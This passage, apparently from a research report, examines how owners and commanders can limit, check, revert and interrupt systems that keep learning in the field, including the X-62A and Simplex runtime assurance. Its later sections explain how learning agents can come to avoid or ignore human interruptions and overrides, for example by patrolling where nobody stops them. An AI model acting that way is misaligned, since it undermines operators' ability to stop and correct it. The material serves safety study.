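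A limit can also tighten automatically. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes constraints that depend on predicted conditions. A driverless car might keep a longer following distance when it predicts dense traffic. If conditions are changing faster than the system can adapt, the method tightens the thresholds or rules out actions that lead towards danger. These constraints apply to the car's actions, not its learning, but the landing aircraft could similarly drop to level 0 when it predicts ice. The prediction could be wrong, so it would be wise to let software lower the level but leave raising it to people.

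Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes a comparable arrangement for personal AI assistants. An assistant would adapt to its user within authorised bounds, under a standing mandate that the user could revoke. Revoking it would end the assistant's authority to act for that user, a blunter measure than lowering a level.

Lowering the level raises the question of what to do with what the system has already learned. Suppose the aircraft has learned a braking of 2.1 at level 3 and then receives an order to go to level 1. If it merely stops learning, it will keep a setting that level 1 forbids. The software could move the braking to 2.7, the nearest permitted value, and the stopping formula shows that this is safe on a 900-metre runway. With a neural network, however, moving the weights partway back produces an untested version that may be worse than both the learned version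 and the approved one. When the level has to fall quickly, reverting to the approved version is safer, even though the system loses everything it has learned.

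## Checking each change before it takes effect

Limits set in advance can still allow bad changes, so an owner may also want to check each change before the system acts on it. Suppose the landing aircraft has overheated its brakes on several hot afternoons. Its learning software calculates that on hot runways it should brake at 2.4 metres per second squared, instead of the approved 3. The software stores the new number as a proposal, and the aircraft keeps flying with the approved version. Engineers, or other software, check the proposal against the safety requirements. If it passes, it runs alongside the approved version for a while without controlling anything. Then somebody with authority adopts it, and a runtime monitor watches the landings. If they go badly, the aircraft reverts to the approved braking.

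This proposal is easy to check because a formula gives the stopping distance, 750 metres. The checker could accept the new braking for 1,000-metre runways and reject it for 800-metre ones, where it leaves only 50 metres to spare. Most changes have no such formula, so the checker needs another way to avoid repeating all the original verification.

### Edits to a plan

One method, for systems with fairly simple plans, comes from Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory that first appeared in 2000. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, which lists the states a system can be in, the actions it can take in each state, and the state that follows each action. Learning means editing this list. Here is a small invented plan for an underwater vehicle that looks for mines:

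| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Scan and find nothing | Searching |
| Searching | Find an object | Inspecting |
| Inspecting | Take a sonar image | Reporting |
| Inspecting | Take a photograph | Reporting |
| Reporting | Send the report | Searching |

Gordon considers two types of safety property. An invariance property forbids something at all times, such as the vehicle touching an object. A response property requires one event to lead eventually to another, such as the vehicle sending a report after every find. Before the vehicle enters use, a program called a model checker searches everything the plan allows to check that both properties hold. This plan passes because it includes no action that touches an object, and after a find the vehicle can only take an image and then send its report.

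Now suppose the camera breaks and the vehicle deletes "take a photograph" from its plan. Let L(S) be the set of all action sequences that the old plan S allows, and S′ the edited plan. Deleting an action cannot create a new sequence, so

L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

The model checker has already shown that every sequence in L(S) has both properties, so every sequence in L(S′) has them too. The vehicle can adopt this edit without another check. Gordon proves that the same is true of any edit that only removes actions or narrows the conditions for moving between states, however large the plan is.

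Suppose instead that the camera works but the pictures are blurred, and the vehicle learns to take another picture before it reports. It edits the plan so that taking a photograph leads back to Inspecting. The plan now allows the vehicle to find an object and keep photographing it forever without sending a report, which breaks the response property. The invariance property still holds because the vehicle has no new action. Adding a new action could break either property.

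In a team, only removals remain safe without a new check. Other edits can break an invariance property even if they add no action. In Gordon's example, rovers deliver samples to a lander on another planet, and the lander must never transmit to Earth during a delivery. If the lander edits its plan so that it keeps transmitting when it used to switch to receiving, a rover may begin a delivery while the lander is still transmitting.

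Removals can still make a plan useless. If the underwater vehicle deleted both ways of taking an image, it would get stuck after its first find. The proof assumes that the learning software always leaves the vehicle a next step.

For other edits, Gordon wrote programs that re-check only what the edit could affect. The tests used three agents with up to 45 states each, which gives about 91,000 joint states. For the largest plans, the average times over 30 runs were:

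| Edit | Type of property | Full re-check | Fastest partial re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single change to a transition | Invariance | 0.40 seconds | Under 0.002 seconds |
| Any single change to a transition | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| New action added to an existing transition | Invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| New action added to an existing transition | Response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

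The check in the last row is nearly half a billion times faster, taking six microseconds instead of 48 minutes, because the program looks only at the edited transition. It rejects any new action that could trigger a duty to respond. If the transition's existing actions all supply a required response, the new one must supply it too. The underwater vehicle could therefore add a magnetic reading as a third way to inspect an object, but not "save the report for later" as an alternative to sending it, because it might then save every report and send none.

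This test never passes an edit that breaks the property, but it often rejects good ones. A third of its verdicts were false alarms on plans with 25 states per agent, and half were on plans with 45. Gordon replies that an agent can try many other edits in the time one full check takes. This is reasonable when several edits would solve the problem, but the rejected edit may be the only one that does. A more general partial check raised no false alarms, but it took 2,424 seconds on the same edits, a saving of only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

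### Why the proofs do not cover neural networks

The proofs rely on the fact that removing part of a plan can only remove behaviour, but removing a connection from a neural network can add behaviour. Suppose a tiny network sounds an alarm when x₁ − x₂ is above zero. With the input (1, 2), the result is −1, so the alarm stays silent. Without the connection from x₂, the result is 1 and the alarm sounds.

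A model checker also needs a finite set of states and an exact property to check, and nobody has an exact definition of what a mine looks like on sonar. Gordon's method does not handle plans with random choices or deadlines either. Other tools can prove some facts about neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one, Reluplex, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 neurons each, and some of the proofs took hours. Later tools handle larger networks, but usually only for narrow properties, such as whether small changes to one picture change the label the network gives it. Engineers generally have to repeat the proof after the weights change.

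Gordon's method could still apply to a system that combines a frozen network with a plan that can change. The network would recognise objects, and the plan, an automaton, would govern how the vehicle responds to them. The owner of an AI agent can likewise do less checking when removing a permission than when granting one. For example, withdrawing the agent's access to a payment system cannot enable it to make a new kind of payment.

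### A trial without authority

After a change passes its checks, the owner can run the changed version in shadow mode. It receives the same inputs as the approved version and records what it would do, but only the approved version acts. Shadow mode suits systems that classify things. If two models classify 10,000 sonar contacts and disagree on 60, people need to examine only those 60 to find out which model is more accurate, though both may be wrong about some of the others.

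A shadow trial would be less useful for the landing aircraft. It might reveal that the software misreads the length of a runway and proposes gentle braking on a short one. But nobody could measure how hot the proposed braking would make the brakes, because it would not be applied. The owner needs real landings to measure that, perhaps on a very long runway with a pilot ready to take over.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a shadow trial of a checker that predicted whether the system should accept AI agents' claims to have finished tasks. The checker agreed with the final outcome in 98.6 per cent of the 1,548 cases that allowed a comparison, and none of the 1,526 claims it rated safe proved to be a false success. But if it had had authority, it would have blocked another 518 claims, about a quarter of all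 the cases, and only two of those deserved to be blocked. Nguyen and Tran therefore kept its role advisory.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats each lesson an agent learns as a hypothesis and tests it in a temporary copy of the agent's memory before storing it permanently. Success on the task that produced a lesson is not enough to justify storing it, because the lesson may be an unsafe shortcut or apply to fewer situations than the agent assumes. In experiments with tool use and long-term memory, this method stored fewer harmful lessons than several existing ways of learning from experience.

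Reading a lesson takes less effort than trying it. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) has a language model compare an agent's old written procedure with the new one. The model gives one score for preserving useful rules and another for avoiding patches that fit only one case, and the system adopts the new procedure if both scores are above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a review can catch a deleted safety rule, but it would probably pass a harmless-looking note like the one on lighting a stove.

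### Who adopts the change

Some recent designs for AI agents let the agent propose a change but not install it. In *EvoAgent* (2026), the agent can read its skills (stored procedures for particular jobs) but cannot write them. The system holds each proposal until the user confirms it, then installs the held copy, so the agent cannot substitute different text after the user has read it. If the skill has changed since the agent made its proposal, the system refuses the update. Unconfirmed proposals expire, and the user can undo a change after it is installed. The developers tested that these controls work, but not whether they improve the agent's performance.

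Nguyen and Tran's design also keeps learning outside the process that delivers work. Suggested fixes, hints and procedures can come from records of past tasks, but a person has to approve each one before the agents can use it. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar separation. The agent's stored procedures are read-only while it works, and other software revises them later, installing only the revisions that pass a set of tests. Human review is optional in this design, so its safety may depend entirely on those tests.

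A system can also adopt changes according to a rule. In Goodman and colleagues' design for Navy image recognition, each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that learning can change. The active weights replace the reserved ones only if they meet the performance and safety standards. The reserved weights must also have failed those standards or, if the owner has told the system to maximise performance, be worse than the active ones. A supervisor must approve the replacement unless the owner has switched that requirement off.

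*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a trade-off in which weak checks let drift through and strict ones delay useful changes. Requiring a person's approval does not remove this trade-off. A reviewer with 50 proposals to read in one morning may approve them all, and even a careful reviewer can miss small losses that add up over many approvals. A jammer facing an unknown radar also has to adapt faster than a person can approve each change. For decisions that fast, people can only approve the range of permitted changes beforehand and rely on software to enforce it.

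### What the system must never do

Requirements for military equipment mostly state what it must do. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that programmes should also write "negative requirements" for a system whose behaviour may change. These state what the system must not do under any conditions, and have the same form as Gordon's invariance properties. For example, an underwater vehicle might have to stay out of a shipping lane regardless of what it has learned about where mines lie.

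Fasano and Silva would enforce these requirements in separate software they call a sidecar. Engineers could replace or retrain the mission software, but the sidecar would still block the same actions. Testers would check every update against the same requirements. The requirements should not depend on one supplier's code, or the navy might lose control of them when it changes supplier.

Separate enforcement is useful underwater, where a vehicle may be out of contact for long periods and nobody can step in. But it is hard to show that something never happens, because testers have to stage many unusual situations and introduce faults, and may still miss the combination that causes it. The thesis sets out a way to manage such programmes but does not test a working sidecar.

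A sidecar must also be able to recognise the forbidden act. It can keep a vehicle out of a shipping lane if it knows the vehicle's position, but it cannot reliably enforce "never attack a fishing boat" if it relies on the same neural network that mistakes the boat for a warship. The navy also still needs ordinary requirements for what the vehicle must do, because a vehicle that never leaves its dock satisfies every prohibition.

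### A simple controller in reserve

Blocking an action can be unsafe, because an aircraft in flight, for example, must do something else instead. Runtime assurance therefore gives the system a second controller. The best-known arrangement is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, but when the system nears an unsafe state, a monitor hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. The complex controller may learn, but it must not be able to alter the monitor or the simple controller.

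The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose the aircraft has adopted its new braking of 2.4 and lands on a 1,000-metre runway, but touches down 300 metres late. It needs 750 metres to stop and has 700. The simple controller, which uses the approved braking of 3, needs only 600. Let v be the aircraft's speed, d the length of runway left and Δ the longest delay before the simple controller's braking takes effect. The learning controller may stay in charge only while

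d − vΔ ≥ v²/(2 × 3)

The left side is the runway that remains if the learning controller releases the brakes completely during the delay, and the right side is the distance the simple controller then needs. With a half-second delay, the monitor has to switch about 397 metres into the landing roll, when the aircraft is moving at 41 metres per second and has 303 metres left. If engineers leave out the delay, the monitor doesn't switch until 200 metres are left. The simple controller then needs all 200, but the aircraft could travel 17 metres during the switch. The flight limits in NASA's F-15 simulations reacted too late for the same reason.

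The formula also assumes that the simple controller can achieve a braking of 3. It cannot do so on ice, so the monitor may approve a landing that no controller could complete. A faulty sensor that reports too much remaining runway can lead to the same mistake. The monitor should therefore have its own sensors where possible, and engineers have to verify the simple controller in every condition in which it might take over. They also need a rule for switching back to the learning controller. Without one, the learning controller may resume as soon as the danger has passed and cause it again, and control may then alternate rapidly between the two.

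Some failures don't violate the condition the monitor checks. A minehunting vehicle can stay on course, at a safe depth and with plenty of battery while it mistakes every mine for a rock. Goodman and colleagues point out that their monitor cannot measure accuracy on live images, because nobody has labelled them. It uses signs of confidence instead, such as how closely an image resembles the training data. These signs were correlated with accuracy in their experiments, but a network can be wrong with high confidence, especially if an opponent has trained it to be.

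Space Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports early tests of such monitors in a DARPA programme. On a small taxiing aircraft, the software detected that something was obscuring the camera's view and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The software also steered the aircraft around an obstacle. Stopping is a good fallback on a taxiway, but in the air the simple controller must be able to keep the aircraft flying.

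### The X-62A

The US Air Force has used this kind of protection to change an aircraft's AI software quickly. The X-62A is a modified F-16 based at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded AI agents into it in early December 2022 and flew it several times over the following days. Less than a year later, the teams flew the agents in practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

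An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's "safety trip system" with letting the team fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Pilots on board could also disconnect the AI. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents have since used an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights.

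This is strong evidence that a fixed safety system can make it practical to fly many versions in quick succession. But the developers trained the agents in simulation and updated them between flights, so the agents were retrained quickly and did not learn in the air. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of how much the agents' behaviour changed, since one line can matter more than a thousand others. It would be more useful to know how often the safety system had to intervene. Also, a system that protects the aircraft does not check whether the AI has intercepted the right target.

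### Reverting

A system that reverts to its approved version may do badly in the conditions that led it to change. If the landing aircraft goes back to its approved braking on a hot runway, its brakes will overheat again. Likewise, the network that Goodman and colleagues tested would still misread strongly rotated digits if they restored its original weights.

This objection is right about some cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the approved version fails once in 10,000 cool landings but once in 50 hot ones, while the learned version fails once in 500 hot ones. If the owner reverts to the approved version after a single failure on a hot runway, failures there become ten times as likely. The owner should compare how the two versions perform in present conditions, rather than compare one failure of the learned version with the approved version's test record. There may be little evidence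 about either version in those conditions. Testers can reduce this problem by trying the approved version, before it enters use, in the conditions most likely to make the system learn.

The objection to reverting is weaker when the surroundings have not changed. Shao and colleagues' refund agent had the same kind of customers as before, so reverting would have removed its bad habit while losing little else. The objection is also weaker when a learned version is failing in ways nobody understands. An approved version may then be preferable even if it has a known fault, such as overheating brakes, because people can plan around it.

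After reverting to its approved braking, the aircraft could also change its mission by diverting to a cooler or longer runway, or by waiting for its brakes to cool between landings. Goodman and colleagues' monitor can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. An owner could also keep several tested versions, including one for hot runways, and choose the most suitable. A damaged aircraft in flight has fewer options, because it cannot wait and its approved version may be designed for an undamaged wing.

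The system also has to stop learning when it reverts, or it may learn the same thing again. If it keeps the record of its hot landings without acting on it, engineers can use the record to develop and test a better version. They need to know which version produced which results. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to track this for AI agents. Every skill has a version number and a link to its predecessor, and the record of each task identifies the version the agent used.

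Owners should practise reverting a system before they need to. Nguyen and Tran designed a procedure in which an operator reviews each case and then restores a known safe state, but their records contain no real use of it, so we don't know how well it works. A drill might reveal that the software restores the weights but not the stored memories, or that other aircraft have already copied the bad lesson. Even a complete restoration cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as paying a refund.

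## How a commander can encourage or discourage learning

A commander can affect what a system learns through permission and influence. Permission sets the limit on learning, which the commander can widen or narrow. The commander can also freeze the system or revert it to the approved version. Within the limit, people influence what the system learns when they rate its results, correct its actions, choose its missions, or decide which learned behaviours to keep and share with other machines.

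What a system learns depends on both the level the commander sets and the conditions it operates in. At level 0 in the earlier table, the landing aircraft will learn nothing, whether the airfield is hot or cold. If the commander raises it to level 2, it is allowed to learn to brake more gently. It will gain little by doing so on a cold airfield, but on a hot one it will probably learn to within days.

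Influence is easier to overlook than permission. Commanders know that freezing a system affects its learning, but they may not realise that sending a minehunting vehicle only to sandy seabeds for six months also affects what it learns. Influence can also teach the wrong behaviour. The customer-service agent described earlier learned from its ratings to hand out refunds. Similarly, a commander who rates patrols only by how fast they finish could teach a vehicle to skip the slow parts of a search.

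### Who may widen and who may narrow

The approving authority could set the maximum amount of learning, the commander could choose any level within that limit, and the operator could lower the level at any time but never raise it. The maximum would be part of the licence that Tate and colleagues proposed. For the landing aircraft, the authority might allow up to level 3. The commander then chooses level 2 because the local runway is 1,000 metres long, and the operator lowers it to level 0 when the wind becomes gusty.

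Letting operators always reduce the level of learning works well for the landing aircraft, whose approved approach speed leaves a good margin in a gust. It works less well for a jammer that meets an unknown radar, because an operator who stops the jammer from learning may lose the aircraft. Less learning is not always safer, so the authority should test the lower levels as carefully as the higher ones and tell operators when a reduction is dangerous.

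The level may also fall gradually. Suppose operators work three shifts a day, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the level is lowered during any shift. The chance that it stays where the commander set it for a week is 0.9²¹, or 11 per cent. If the commander reviews the level only once a week, the system will on average spend more than half its time below the chosen level. Requiring the commander to review every reduction within a day would largely prevent this.

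All this is a proposal, and there seems to be no public example of an armed force using it. NASA's F-15 pilots could choose between two sets of flight limits, but they were flying a research aircraft. Armed forces have generally limited what a system may do. In 2018 Rear Admiral Mark Darrah, who ran the US Navy's unmanned aviation programmes, called this "directive autonomy", as Pomerleau reported. Planners told a system where to go or what parameters to stay within, and did not let it make decisions outside them. Darrah said much work remained on setting such parameters for machines that learn. In 2025 the Department of Defense still described its models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

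### Narrowing at once, widening slowly

Should it be as easy to widen a limit as to narrow it? Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, considered a similar question about permission to act, rather than to learn, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His rule is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". In his main example, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) loses its datalink and satellite navigation, and its software withdraws some of its permissions. The link then returns intermittently. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, an opponent can turn the permission on and off with short bursts of jamming.

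The argument may be even stronger for learning, because an opponent who controls when a system learns also controls what it learns from. Suppose a patrol vehicle stops learning when its sensors become unreliable and resumes as soon as they recover. An opponent could jam them for 55 seconds of every minute and stage a deception in the other five. The vehicle would learn only from the deception. If it had to record ten minutes of uninterrupted, reliable data before it resumed, the same trick would stop it from learning anything, which is probably less harmful than learning from the deception.

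Oktenli would also tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it, including the version of the model. If the version changes before the weapon acts, the permission lapses. Applied strictly, this rule would cancel a learning system's permission every time it learned something. A more practical rule would tie permission to a tested level, such as level 2 with its range of braking, and cancel it only if the system leaves that range or the conditions change.

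One objection is that an opponent will jam continuously to keep the permissions narrow. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat the jamming either, and that designers should decide beforehand what the weapon may still do, such as navigate or return to a set area. This reply works better for most learning systems than for weapons, because a system that has stopped learning can still use what it knows and store data for later. The jammer with the unknown radar is again an exception.

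In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that a high-stakes action should wait a limited time for authorisation and be abandoned if none arrives. A request to widen learning could follow the same rule, so that the permitted level stays the same if the commander is too busy to answer. Oktenli also wants the permission check kept outside the AI, so that an opponent cannot bypass it by misleading the model. A limit on learning also needs to be kept outside the AI, or the system could learn to bypass it.

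*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that could make such requests. It works at four levels of autonomy: a person does the task, approves each action first, supervises, or is absent. The system uses past approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how people will respond at each level, and it chooses the level with the lowest total cost, including human help. It must ask a person before trying a level it is not yet allowed to use.

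Basich and colleagues treat the highest level of autonomy that a system can handle without overrides as its true competence. But an operator who has stopped paying attention doesn't override anything, so the system would look more competent than it is. Before agreeing to a higher level, a commander should find out whether the operator was paying attention.

### What a commander needs to know first

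Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024) expect commanders to decide whether to use models developed through machine learning. Their briefing from a US Navy research centre, *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, lists questions that decision-makers should be able to get answered. Are present conditions within the range of the training data? If not, does another argument cover the difference, or could more data settle the matter? Did the developers work rigorously enough to give the confidence this mission needs, and could extra monitoring help?

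For the aircraft with the hot brakes, the answers might be that its tests covered runways up to 35°C and that today's runway is at 41°C. The commander could ask for a few landings on a much longer runway first, or allow level 1 with an engineer checking the brakes after each flight.

The question about rigour is harder to answer for behaviour learned in the field, because no developer produced it. The commander can instead ask how the software checked each change and how many landings the aircraft has made since the last change, because earlier landings provide little evidence about the present settings.

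### Odd or wrong

Even with good evidence, a commander will sometimes see behaviour that nobody has seen before. In 2012, Lange and colleagues wrote that commanders must be able to distinguish aberrant behaviour from behaviour that is "optimal but quirky", a problem they considered central. In their patrol simulation, described earlier, they had to watch for some time and then more or less guess why the vehicles moved as they did. They also describe experiments in which controllers that learned purely from practice scored well but drove backwards or slammed the controls rapidly from side to side.

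In 2013 Lange and colleagues warned that operators may misread new but correct behaviour and interrupt it. For example, a person watching a vehicle drive backwards might reasonably stop it. They also saw the opposite danger, that an operator who knows strange behaviour can be right may start to excuse all of it.

Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, was the first in the service to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone intended to fly with crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) argues that operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits. For example, if a corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a person would change the route slightly, but a drone may cut the corner to cover more ground. Existing manuals treat behaviour that nobody programmed as a fault. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of manuals for these aircraft, but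 according to Search, no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

Search wants that guidance to use probabilities instead of intuition. A simple calculation shows how they could help. Let p be the chance that a surprising action is wrong, H the harm if it is wrong and nobody stops it, and B the benefit lost if it is right and somebody does. Stopping it is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

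p > B / (B + H)

Whether the operator should wait or immediately override the same surprise depends on how much harm could follow. If the worst result of cutting the corner is a gap in the patrol, and the harm from that gap is four times the possible benefit, the operator should step in only if p is above 20 per cent. If another aircraft is close by and the harm from a collision would be 999 times the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

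Search overrode the software on its first live flight in one of these aircraft. The aircraft was supposed to hold an altitude and airspeed within a set area, but it made a turn that Search considered inappropriate. Search ordered it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. This was sensible even if p was small, because so much was at stake and there was so little to gain from the turn.

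Field learning makes p harder to estimate. Search describes a trained model whose tendencies people can measure, for example in a simulator. If the model keeps learning, those measurements describe an earlier version, and the operator's sense of what is normal also goes out of date.

The operator can still compare the action with the mission. Lange and colleagues list six duties of a commander, which include advancing the plan, countering the enemy, and making sure units follow procedures that prevent mistakes such as firing on friendly forces. Cutting the corner would be wrong if it broke a procedure that keeps the patrol away from another unit, even if it looked clever and advanced the plan.

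A commander can also influence learning so that the resulting behaviour is easier to recognise. Lange and colleagues describe FALCONET, a method that first trains a controller to imitate a person and then lets it improve through practice. The resulting controllers performed at least as well as those trained by practice alone, and they kept small habits of the people who trained them. But familiar behaviour can still be wrong, and an operator may be slower to notice a mistake in a machine that drives like a colleague.

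### When an intervention teaches

An operator who stops a system may also teach it something, intentionally or not. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, an outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in and only meant to keep the robot dry.

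Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step, the robot receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′. An algorithm called Q-learning moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, moves it towards

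r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next. Once the robot is outside, the best available action is to carry a box, so Q-learning still values going out at about 1 and the robot keeps going. Sarsa counts the shutdowns as well and arrives at 0.5, so the robot stays in.

For this to work, the software has to record the shutdown as a different action by the robot. If it recorded the shutdown as a failed attempt to carry a box, Q-learning would also learn that carrying boxes brings little reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, set up in this way, eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa does not, unless it is modified slightly so that its update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

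The proof applies only in the limit of unlimited experience, so a vehicle on a three-week mission may still be biased by its interruptions. It also assumes that there are a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and that the robot keeps trying every action in all of them.

To allow this, the software must sometimes ignore the stop button. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, it ignores a press at step t with probability c/ln t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the exploration. Such a button might be acceptable in a simulator, but few commanders would accept it on a weapon.

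Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other kinds of override and other algorithms. They show that an algorithm's response to overrides cannot be predicted from whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a better one, as Q-learning does, although researchers had thought this was the important difference. One version of Sarsa ignores overrides just as Q-learning does, while the usual version learns to avoid situations where overrides are likely to follow. Methods that search for whatever policy earns the most reward, such as evolutionary algorithms, can also learn to avoid triggering an override. The method in Lange and colleagues' patrol simulation evolves its networks, so it appears to belong to this last group. A version that kept evolving in the field might learn to patrol where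 nobody interrupts it.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. To a learning algorithm, a broken part can look much like an override, because in both cases the system chooses one action and another happens. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores such changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

Teams add another difficulty because stopping one vehicle changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends Orseau and Armstrong's definition to teams in which people can interrupt each member separately.

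### Corrections as lessons

Owners often want a robot to learn from being stopped, although Orseau and Armstrong assume that they do not. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls learning from human takeovers "an established route" in robotics, and describes a robot that updates after each takeover while its operator continues to correct it. Of the ways a commander can influence learning, this one has the most practical work behind it, though mainly in laboratories and with robot arms, not military units.

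An interruption alone can teach a system the wrong lesson. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander with a supervisor who pressed an emergency stop whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with an existing method that teaches a system only to avoid being stopped, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it was never stopped again but also never landed.

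The stop had indicated only what the lander should avoid, and many useless behaviours also avoided it. Pronovost and colleagues improved the result by penalising the system for moving away from its earlier policy as well as for being stopped. Under that policy the lander performed far from perfectly, but it did at least attempt to land. A limit on how far a system may move from its approved version could similarly help by ruling out many of the useless ways to avoid an interruption.

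A correction carries more information than a stop, but it can be mistaken. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three handling tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. People usually stepped in because the robot had stopped making progress, rather than because it had just made a bad move. Its latest action was about as good when they intervened as when they didn't. Their corrections were worse than the demonstrations people gave, and often differed from what the robot later learned to do successfully. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot would do better from the right.

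An ambush or a long sonar search may show no progress for hours. If impatient operators keep stepping in and the system learns from each correction, it may learn not to wait.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion. The robot gets a bonus for trying what the person did, but the bonus matters less as interventions become rarer, and the reward for the task determines what the robot finally learns. They had to keep the bonus out of the estimates for earlier steps, because otherwise the robot could have learned to repeat whatever had made the person step in. Robots trained this way succeeded 10 to 50 per cent more often than those trained with competing methods.

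A commander may stop the system because it did something wrong, because the commander would have done it differently, or because a fishing boat has entered the area. The system should learn from the first kind of stop, treat the second as a suggestion and learn nothing from the third. It can't tell them apart unless somebody records the reason, so either the controls need a quick way to do that or a person has to sort the stops after the mission. Until the reasons are known, it is probably safer to store the stops without learning from them.

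Helping to train a system can also change how people regard it. Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021), in *Dancing With Algorithms*, found that letting users give feedback on how unmanned vehicles searched an area increased their preference for the learned behaviour and their trust in it. That could make operators less likely to interrupt the system needlessly. But a commander who has helped to train a system may also be too ready to widen its limit, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the evidence.

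### Time, skill and pressure

The strongest practical evidence against frequent intervention comes from SESU, a US Army and DARPA programme that simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* quotes an expert on the programme as saying that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". Interrupting the robots slowed their reactions, made them depend on a radio link that an opponent could jam, and restricted them to tactics that people could think of.

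These problems are serious, but the evidence for them is weak. The speakers were anonymous, and the simulation was much simpler than a real battlefield. The report gives no figures and doesn't show how many of the interruptions were mistaken. It says that most unusual tactics an AI tries do not work, so outside a simulator some interruptions would presumably have saved vehicles or lives. SESU is best read as a warning that soldiers will interrupt often unless their training and equipment give them reasons not to.

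Commanders may also lack the skill to improve on a machine's decisions. Lange and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which automated systems diagnosed psychological conditions more accurately than clinicians. Clinicians who used the systems as an aid were still less accurate than the systems alone. A commander who adjusts a learning system by instinct might similarly make it worse.

Attention is limited too. Search estimates that one person could manage perhaps hundreds of drones on fixed patrols, but only one while landing it by joystick. A fighter pilot racing to an interception might be able to give a drone one instruction every five minutes. A pilot that busy can't review what several drones have learned. *UniIntervene++* (2026) addresses a similar shortage of operator attention in robotics by letting a software agent decide when to step in and what to do, with a human takeover as the last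 resort. This saves the operator's time, but somebody has to verify the software agent, which in this design also learns.

The division of authority described above avoids part of the problem because it requires few decisions during a mission. The approving authority does the technical work beforehand, and the commander picks from a short list of tested levels before the mission. During the mission, people mostly need to decide whether to lower the level. The commander still needs some expertise to choose, so a unit might need an engineer who can explain what each level would mean in that day's mission.

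Pressure in combat is harder to deal with. A commander who lost two aircraft to a new radar this morning will want the highest level of learning tonight, and may want more than anybody has tested. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp expect states to take people out of decisions altogether if the state's survival depends on it. A maximum set by somebody outside the battle offers some protection. But if whoever sets it takes a month to answer an urgent request to raise it, units will be tempted to find a way around the limit. An emergency procedure would work better. It could, for example, allow a higher level for one aircraft and one mission, with the permission expiring afterward.

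### Responsibility for what a system has learned

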